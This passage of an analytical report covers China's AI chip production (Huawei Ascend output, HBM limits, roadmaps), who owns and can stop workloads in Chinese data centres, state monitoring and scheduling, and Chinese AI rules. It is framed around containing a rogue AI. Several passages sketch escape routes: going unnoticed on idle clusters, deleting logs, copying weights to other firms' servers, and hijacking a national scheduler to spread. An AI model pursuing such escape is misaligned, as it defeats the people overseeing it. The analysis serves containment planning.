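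The new chips lower the average because a 950 counts for less than the older 910C, which is partly due to how Epoch AI measures chips. The 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed. But the 950 is faster for a model that runs in 8-bit floating point, as long as memory doesn't hold it back. It reaches 1 petaflop, while the 910C has to use 16-bit arithmetic and reaches about 0.76.

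Production targets can also conflate chips with dies. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* was a typical headline in September 2025. Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans, which IEEE ComSoc reprinted, explained that the projections included dies Huawei already had in storage and relied on Huawei's own yield estimates. Each 910C chip requires two dies and memory to go with them.

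Estimates of market share disagree even more. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he believed Ascend had a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia, but Huawei gave no data to support this, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. IDC's figures for the first half of the year contradict his claim, with 34% for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei. But the brokerage Bernstein expected about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei over the whole year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

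IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would equal only about 100,000 H100e. If they were all smuggled B200s, they would equal about 1.7 million H100e, nearly twice Huawei's output for the year. Neither case is realistic, but the gap between them shows that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power.

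Huawei's other sales claims are easier to reconcile with outside estimates. In September it said that customers had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A full supernode links 384 chips, so this would be up to about 400,000 910Cs, below the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counted by the end of 2025. The 910C had sold out in China by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026), and Xu said that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand.

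### The other Chinese chipmakers

Four other Chinese companies together shipped about two-thirds as many AI chips as Huawei in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan give IDC's market shares, which translate into the following approximate numbers:

| Company | Share of chips shipped in China | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
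| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |

T-Head's earlier chips averaged only 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, so 140,000 of them would add about as much as 21,000 H100s. Newer models may be more powerful.

These companies also compete with Huawei for parts. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others increase production. As long as memory is the limit, any HBM that goes to Cambricon is unavailable to Huawei, so a rise in one company's sales doesn't necessarily mean that China is making more chips overall.

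### Huawei's next chips

Huawei now plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year. Its April 2026 slides still listed the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). In September, it brought the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one. The table below uses the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, with the 8-bit speeds converted to H100e.

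| Chip | Planned release | H100e | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 1.0 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 3.6 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

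The new dates make one of Epoch AI's forecasts look too pessimistic about Huawei. Before September, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 4-bit arithmetic, based on 35 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 petaflops for Huawei's 950. If Huawei's 960DT and 960PR both arrive on schedule, the 960DT would cut that ratio to about 9 in early 2027, and the 960PR would cut it to between 4 and 5 later in the year.

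But better chips may not increase China's total computing power by much. The 960DT does twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT but needs twice as much memory, so each gigabyte of HBM supports the same amount of computing in either chip. As long as HBM limits production, switching to the 960DT gives Huawei fewer, stronger chips with about the same total H100e. Buyers would still benefit, since a model would need fewer chips and the memory would be faster.

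### The outlook to 2030

How fast Huawei can grow depends first on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. This would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two parts:

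gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total advantage of about 100 times. The overall gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster than Huawei's.

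Epoch AI's rough, optimistic scenario for 2030 has Chinese companies starting 2 million memory wafers a month and using 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Even this is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but around seven to ten times all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

SMIC's manufacturing process is the next limit. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, because Chinese replacements for the most advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans much larger gains, so it will have to put more or bigger dies in each package. Bigger dies have lower yields, and when a large package fails, Huawei loses all the logic and memory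 inside it.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which bonds one logic die on top of another. This fits twice as many transistors of the same size into the same footprint, and some signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across. Huawei is trying this first on its Kirin phone chips. For the 2026 model, it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, and either 41% less power at equal performance or a 13% higher top speed.

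Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A stack works only if both dies work. At the defect density in the phone-chip example, about half of two-die stacks for a phone would work, but only 1% to 2% of those for an 800 mm² AI chip, before counting bonding failures. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack dies made with a far more advanced process.

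Epoch AI's figure of 1 million H100e for 2028 could still be too low, because it leaves out chips that don't use HBM. These make up half of Huawei's planned production in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in the earlier roadmap that Huawei would make more of them, but the 960PR's memory will be only a quarter as fast as the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei may use cheaper memory again. Making 750,000 of the 960PR in 2028 would add about 760,000 H100e. This possibility deserves some weight, since Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 failed for the same reason.

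Production would also exceed the forecast if CXMT's yields rose quickly towards SK Hynix's, or if Huawei could stack AI chips before 2030, but neither seems close. Smuggling more HBM would help Huawei, but to reach even 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028, it would have to smuggle ten times as much as Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of over $40 billion.

### What production still needs from abroad

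Foreign governments can slow this production, but they can't stop it quickly. SMIC and CXMT have both stockpiled foreign tools, and Patel and colleagues say CXMT bought several years' worth in 2024 alone. When the United States announces new restrictions, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders. Some of the older lithography machines that ASML is still allowed to sell to China can make 7-nanometre chips. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment.

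The tools for stacking chips are even easier to get. Epoch AI found that export controls cover some of the machines that etch and fill the vertical connections, but not the ones that align and bond the dies. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

China's remaining dependence on foreign suppliers gives other governments some influence over how many chips it can make in future years, but none over the chips it already has. Nearly all Ascend chips are in China, since Huawei sells only small quantities abroad. Cutting off SMIC's supply of tools would not remove a rogue AI that was already running on them.

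## Who builds China's data centres, and who decides how they are used?

Cloud companies, telecom operators, local governments, Huawei and AI developers own data centres in China, and each largely decides what runs on its own machines. The central government influences where they build and is trying to join their capacity into one national network. At the end of 2025, its national platform could assign work to about 7% of the country's AI computing power, according to National Data Administration figures reported by Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

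### East Data, West Computing

In 2022, 80% of China's computing power was in the east of the country and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The government therefore started a programme called East Data, West Computing, under which eastern companies send suitable work over fast lines to data centres inland. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, planned eight hubs. Irene and Nick point out in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for ChinaTalk, that only four of them are remote: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Three others surround Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the last covers the big western cities of Chengdu and Chongqing.

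The main attraction of the west is cheap power. Data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the chips and the building. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years.

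Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia supports Zakaria's view. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, and the site cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If the equipment ran at full load all year, the lower Inner Mongolian price would save:

170,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.45 yuan ≈ 670 million yuan (about $97 million)

That is 1.5% of the cost of the site. A company could reasonably give this up to be near its engineers and customers.

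Distance also causes a small delay. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that data takes about 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs, which hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer. But a newspaper under the industry ministry found in March 2026 that many eastern companies were reluctant to move their work west because of delays. It also found that some western hubs had mostly general-purpose processors and that skilled staff were scarce. These last two problems seem more serious for AI work.

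By June 2024 China had directly invested 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) in the hubs, and total investment connected with them had passed 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024). A much larger plan followed in September 2026, with a budget of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) by the end of 2030 for information infrastructure of all kinds, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Its target for AI computing power is 9,800 exaflops, about 4.5 times the official figure for June 2026.

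The programme has moved less inland than its name suggests. Irene and Nick cite 2025 figures from a state research institute that list the eastern provinces of Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu ahead of Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. They conclude that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. However, Inner Mongolia had about one-seventh of the country's AI computing power in May 2026, so "fake" is too strong a word there. It may be a special case, because its main sites offer cheap power only a few hundred kilometres from Beijing.

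### The plan for a national network

In April 2026 China's leaders made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The goal is for companies to buy computing power as easily as they buy electricity, without needing to know which data centre supplies it.

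The industry ministry's action plan and the explanation it published in June 2025 describe how this should work:

- **Registration.** A national node gives each block of capacity a unique identifier, so that customers can look it up.
- **Connection.** Owners adopt common standards, so that customers can reach machines with different owners and different chips in the same way.
- **Scheduling.** Platforms match each job to suitable machines and send it there, if necessary to another owner or province.

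The national node already exists, and a Shanghai government notice from 2026 describes the regional and industry nodes that are to connect to it. By September, officials had approved 17 regional nodes, and more than 70 transmission channels linked the hubs with other areas. The ministry aims to connect the "public" computing power of leading companies in 2026 and hopes to connect nearly all of the country's public computing power by 2028. "Public" here seems to mean capacity that outsiders can rent, which would exclude a company's private cluster.

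Computing power is much harder to pool than electricity, partly because a program written for Nvidia's CUDA can't run unchanged on Huawei's chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that matching jobs to machines is a very complex optimisation problem. The best choice depends on how far the data is from the chips and on what each stage of the work requires. In an April 2026 report on AI computing services, the ministry's own research institute named similar obstacles, including mixed hardware and slow networks.

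### What the government can see and direct

The central government knows a good deal about the equipment in large data centres. In January 2025, as part of a national survey, Shanghai's economic commission told companies to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks on the ministry's China Computing Power Platform. A second survey, by the ministry, the NDRC and the National Data Administration, covered facilities as of 31 March 2025. Shanghai's instructions for the second survey list the number of chips, the share made in China, the proportion of racks in use and the designed energy efficiency, but not the customers or the models running on the chips.

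The first survey's threshold of 100 racks leaves out many small sites. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so 100 racks come to 250 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s at the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster. A very large model with a terabyte of weights fills 13 H100s, so a centre just under the threshold could run roughly a dozen copies without having to register.

Surveys also go out of date, so the ministry is replacing them with automatic reporting. Its January 2026 notice called for automated monitoring of all 31 mainland provinces and the most important computing companies by the end of the year. In September, the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring through the China Computing Power Platform. This may be true of the largest operators, but China Daily's account doesn't give the share of facilities covered. Nationwide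 monitoring would also be a rapid improvement, since the National Data Administration's platform monitored only a little over half of the official total in December 2025.

The government can monitor far more computing power than it can assign work to. By the end of 2025, the National Data Administration monitored 1,129 facilities through its platform but could assign work to only 110,000 petaflops of capacity. In April 2026, the agency's head, Liu Liehong, still described nationwide monitoring and dispatch as priorities, according to CGTN (2026).

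Scheduling also seems to depend largely on owners volunteering. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invited owners to apply to put their machines on the city's platforms. Those that joined had to promise to connect their machines, report their capacity and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. An owner that did not apply could presumably keep running its own jobs.

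None of this provides a general way to shut programs down. A scheduler chooses where to send new jobs and may be able to cancel the ones it sent, but it has no obvious way to stop a program that reached the machine by another route, such as a direct contract with the owner or a break-in. The ministry says the monitoring is meant to match supply with demand, which requires knowing how busy the chips are but not what they are computing.

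### Who could stop a workload

The people who can stop a program fastest are those who run the machines. Who can give them orders depends on who owns the data centre:

| Owner | Examples | Who can stop a job directly | Who could instruct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Alibaba, Tencent | The company's engineers | Company management, regulators |
| Telecom operators | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | The operator's engineers | Head office, the central government as owner and regulator |
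| Local governments | City computing centres | The city's staff or a contractor | City or provincial government |
| Huawei | Horinger | Huawei's engineers | Company management, regulators |
| AI developers | DeepSeek's planned site | The developer's engineers | Company management, regulators |

An AI developer that rents its chips also depends on the owner, who can cut off its access. The table describes practical control but does not cover which laws an agency would rely on or how fast it could act.

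The state telecom operators are probably the easiest for Beijing to direct, and they are becoming major owners of AI data centres. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of them, about 40 times the power of Horinger, though not all of this capacity is necessarily built. Cloud companies are private, but regulators instruct them too. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*. Stopping one program among thousands would be harder than cancelling a chip order, because a company's engineers would first have to find out which machines the program was using.

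Local governments are probably the weakest part of any Chinese effort to contain a rogue AI. Beijing can give them orders, but many built computing centres as development projects, and a city that struggled to find customers may also struggle to find good security staff.

### Idle chips and full ones

Some of these local centres are largely empty. Irene and Nick cite a report in Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, about one centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers were busy less than 30% of the time, so at most about 15% of the centre's potential capacity was in use. Running it cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year. The same newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing projects in operation in late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction.

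But other owners can't get enough chips. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and the company blamed the shortage of AI chips. In Shenzhen, customers had booked the whole first phase of a city computing cluster, according to a South China Morning Post (SCMP) report cited by Digital Today. Dagong Credit, a Chinese credit-rating agency, says temporary shortages coexist with long-term idleness.

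The idle machines are probably often the wrong kind or in the wrong place. A general-purpose processor in Gansu is not much use to a company that needs thousands of connected AI chips near Shanghai. A national network could solve part of this problem. At the core site of the national supercomputing internet in Zhengzhou, an executive of the operator, Sugon, claimed that moving jobs between centres had raised use across the network from under 50% to full load, according to a July 2026 newspaper feature. The network can't stay at full load for long, though, because it needs spare capacity for busy periods.

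Idle chips are a bigger worry than busy ones for containing a rogue AI. If a rogue AI took over a fully booked cluster, it would slow down paying customers, who would complain. On a half-empty cluster, it might go unnoticed until someone checked the logs or the electricity bill.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete would have to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. It is unclear how strictly officials apply this guidance in late 2026, or how many existing centres have had to change their chips.

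Recent state-backed projects fit the policy. Shenzhen's cluster uses 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, and the Zhengzhou site also runs on Chinese accelerators. The government can partly check whether owners comply, because the 2025 survey collected data on the share of Chinese-made chips in each facility.

If the guidance holds, state-funded centres will increasingly run Chinese chips, and the remaining Nvidia chips will be concentrated in private companies' centres. An escaped AI that could only use Nvidia's software would then be mostly confined to those private centres, which the government can regulate but does not own.

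### Horinger

Horinger is the best-documented large Huawei site. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 81,000 H100e, equal to roughly 4% of China's stock at the end of 2025. It had 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, and reached its current size in August. Epoch AI expects another building to open in December 2026, raising the total to 104,000, and a building for 950DT chips to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

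Epoch AI gets the dates from satellite images. A building probably counts as running when construction looks complete and the cooling fans show the coloured smears that moving objects leave in such images. Computing power is less certain because it depends on power estimates, company statements and assumptions about which chips are inside. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its figure from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e, and it now assumes about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

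Huawei owns the chips, so its engineers could shut them down without asking another company. An outside observer with satellite images could tell that the site was still drawing power, but not whether a particular AI was still running there.

### DeepSeek's planned site

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer known for its freely downloadable models, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarised in Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that DeepSeek has not confirmed the order, and that part of the site, at Ulanqab,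 could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. Going by Epoch AI's power figures for the 950DT building at Horinger, they would draw a little under 300 megawatts. Bloomberg describes the whole site as roughly one gigawatt, so DeepSeek must expect to add many more chips.

Supply may delay the project. The order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei has other customers. Bloomberg reported that delivery could take more than a year. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plan to train on them, which suggests that it still prefers Nvidia's chips for training.

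If DeepSeek builds the site, the same company will develop the model, own the data centre and employ the people who can switch it off. This makes a shutdown simple if DeepSeek notices a problem and wants to act. Otherwise, there will be no separate owner to notice unusual activity or cut DeepSeek off.

### Shantou

The computing cluster at Shantou, on the coast of Guangdong, serves customers abroad and sits next to a station where international submarine cables come ashore. It opened on 13 November 2026 with Ascend 950DT chips. A foreign user sends a request, the chips in Shantou run the model, and the answer goes back through the cable. The local slogan for this business is "token export", after the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

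Three companies share control of an Ascend 950DT computing cluster in Shantou, according to ITHome's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用*. China Telecom provides the building and the network, and Huawei provides the computing hardware. Guangdong Tianyima, a local technology company, paid for the project and operates it. Tianyima could stop a customer's program, and China Telecom could presumably disconnect the whole cluster.

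The cluster is small. It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to an SCMP report cited by ServerNews. Epoch AI's estimates for the 950DT building at Horinger come to about $67,000 per chip, including the building and power supply. At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy about 2,200 chips, or 1,100 H100e. The true number may be higher because China Telecom already had the building.

The wider business in Shantou is growing fast from a low base. Foreign and domestic reports put daily use at 100 million tokens in April and 100 billion about half a year later. The later figure is less than 0.1% of the 140 trillion tokens a day that China was using in March. Local officials have also registered foreign demand for more than 3 trillion tokens a day, but ITHome warns that this is not the same as actual use.

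The Shantou cluster's location matters more than its size because the landing station there carries about 52% of China's international bandwidth, according to UDN's *算力出海不只概念 陸首個Token出海算力集群啟用*. The cluster's chips are Chinese and under Chinese law, but its business depends on traffic from abroad, so it is not separate from foreign networks.

### One pool or many?

China's data centres form many separate pools of computing power, all subject to the same law. They share a partial register and a small scheduling system, and the government hopes to expand both. In October 2026, central guidelines still listed the national computing network as something to build, according to People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

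Even the public part of the system has several centres. The core site in Zhengzhou can offer customers more than 100,000 AI chips and has its own scheduling role, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). Chongqing's government wants 100,000 petaflops of schedulable AI computing power by 2027, nearly as much as the national platform had at the end of 2025. The city also plans to support a cluster of at least 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away.

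Companies may not want a single scheduler either. Fang Lei, an executive at a computing provider, told China Securities Journal that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different clouds, because they care most about the cost. He thinks the state should build the underlying fast network and leave the rest to competition. That would still give Beijing better information, but companies would keep the power to move or stop jobs.

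To remove an AI that had spread to several owners' machines, Beijing would today have to contact each owner, and each owner would have to find the program on its own machines. A complete national network would make it easier to find the owners and reach them all at once. It would also create a risk that an AI could gain control of the shared scheduler and send copies of itself to many data centres as ordinary jobs.

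## What do Chinese rules require of those who run AI?

Chinese law regulates public AI services, the networks they run on, and the data and technology that leave the country. None of the main national rules requires companies to report large training runs or large chip rentals, and none yet requires developers in general to be able to shut down their models. Work on a comprehensive AI law had stalled by October 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), so the duties come from several rules with different purposes.

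| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Main enforcer | Covers models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI measures (2023) | Providers of public AI services in China | Assess security, file the algorithm | Internet regulator | No |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025, in force 2026) | Anyone running a network | Secure it, keep logs, check some users' identities | Internet regulator, police | Yes, through the network |
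| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Anyone running a network | Report serious incidents within hours | Internet regulator | Yes, through the network |
| Data-export rules | Anyone sending certain data abroad | Get an assessment, contract or certificate | Internet regulator | Yes, if the data leave China |
| Technology-export registration (2026) | Exporters of listed technologies | Register before the transfer | Commerce ministry | Yes, if the technology leaves China |

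### Offering a model to the public

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) jointly with six other ministries and agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

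The assessment is mostly about what the model writes. Providers work from a technical document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. It calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Its list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values". It also advises providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it includes no tests for these.

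Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally for months without filing it. A service sold only to foreigners, like the one at Shantou, would probably be exempt too.

Rules on scientific ethics from 2023 require outside experts to review certain research projects, including projects to develop highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk. The review covers the project's plan and doesn't include monitoring what the trained model does.

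### Running the machines

The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks regardless of the software they run, so it covers a company's private AI cluster as well as a public cloud. Operators have to protect their networks against intrusion, keep network logs for at least six months, prepare an emergency plan and assist the police and state security agencies. If an AI broke into a Chinese data centre, investigators would naturally start looking for it in those logs, unless it had deleted them.

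China's amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The amendments raise fines, extend the law's reach abroad and add an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* explains that the new Article 20 promotes research, algorithms, training data and computing power. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* adds that the changes also strengthen ethical oversight and risk monitoring. But Article 20 sets goals for the state and gives data centre owners no new duties.

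The wider reach abroad may matter more for containing a rogue AI, because it could let Beijing penalise a foreign developer whose AI had attacked Chinese networks. Legislators presumably had human attackers in mind, though.

Two laws require identity checks. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to establish who their customers are before providing internet access, messaging and some other services. The law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, extends this requirement to server hosting and cloud services. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't lawfully rent chips to an anonymous customer. But it doesn't have to ask what the customer will run on them, or tell the government that someone has rented 10,000 chips. The checks also don't apply to owners who use their own chips.

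China is now trying to give AI agents identities as well. In June 2026 it issued its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which includes a unified identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). The standard is a guideline. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more standards of this kind, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan doesn't settle how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for a user. Such identities could help a data centre tell its authorised agents from others, but they would do little on machines that also accept programs without one.

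### Reporting an incident

China's deadlines for reporting cyberattacks and failures are short. The national measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to both Chinese and foreign operators (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025). An operator is anyone who owns or administers a network or provides services over one (Mondaq, *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*).

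An ordinary operator has four hours to report an incident to the provincial office of the CAC, which then has one hour to pass a major incident on to the national office. For critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks, these deadlines shrink to one hour and 30 minutes respectively, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The national office should therefore hear of a major incident within five hours if it affects an ordinary network, or an hour and a half if it affects critical infrastructure. Central government bodies have two hours for their first report, according to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), and any operator that suspects a crime must also tell the local police.

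The reporting deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so an AI that nobody has noticed triggers no report. Even if someone notices it, the operator may not have to report it, because the rule covers only incidents that are serious enough. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a leak of more than a million people's personal information. An AI that quietly ran on a few dozen spare chips might do nothing comparable.

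Lawyers disagree about this threshold. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the deadlines apply to incidents of every severity, which would cover almost any break-in by an AI. Mayer Brown, Morgan Lewis, DLA Piper and Mondaq think they apply only to the more serious grades, and Mondaq cites Article 4 of the measures. The majority is probably right, since provincial offices could hardly handle a report of every minor intrusion within four hours.

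The measures are also poorly suited to cases where a developer's own model escapes. If the model copied its weights to another company's servers, the developer might have to report a data leak, and the other company an intrusion. Neither report would necessarily show that an AI had acted on its own.

### Sending data and models abroad

China restricts exports of personal information and of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. A company needs a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, depending on the type and quantity of data. Since March 2024, the security assessment has applied to important data and to the personal information of more than a million people. Data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back are exempt if the company adds no Chinese personal information or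 important data. This exemption suits services for foreign users, such as Shantou's.

Model weights are neither personal information nor, in most cases, important data. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controlling them as technology. Their draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, 6 of them prohibited and 17 restricted, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a law firm's analysis. It would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

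- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights.
- It ranks among the best in the world, which Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives as the top ten on relevant leaderboards.

Some existing models would qualify. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have at least 2 trillion parameters. Separate entries in the draft cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data, agents for places such as defence networks, and technology for computing clusters.

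The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but one part was binding from the start. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, even if the deal was already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence. Registration informs the government of the transfer but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

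The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control, and it names malicious code and attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers. According to its explanation of the draft, which ITHome reprinted, a company could still get an automatic licence, almost as soon as it applied, to release a model's weights for free download or to run the model in a data centre it owns abroad. Selling access to a model that stays in China wouldn't count as an export.

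The draft would therefore give Beijing more control over commercial deals than over the spread of models. Because it applies when a company hands over technology, a company that trained a model and kept it in China would need no export licence, however large the training run.

### Rules for AI agents

The Chinese documents that come closest to requiring an off switch are about AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. The agencies ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking, intervening in and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over decisions.

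This is a policy document, so a company that ignored it would not necessarily be breaking a law. But the government has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore. The standard could make the request to block misbehaving agents binding, depending on how it defines an agent and whether it covers agents that companies use only internally.

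Companies have promised something similar. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, published a voluntary pact on AI agents. It includes monitoring and a "circuit breaker" for abnormal behaviour, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Several signatories own large data centres, which makes the promise more useful, but the published summary includes no penalty for breaking it.

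Binding rules can quickly change what companies do. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed their personalised agents on 15 July 2026, the day rules on AI services that imitate people came into force (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). Doubao called its closure a product adjustment, and an analyst thought weak commercial prospects also played a part, but the shared date is unlikely to be a coincidence.

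### What the official safety framework says

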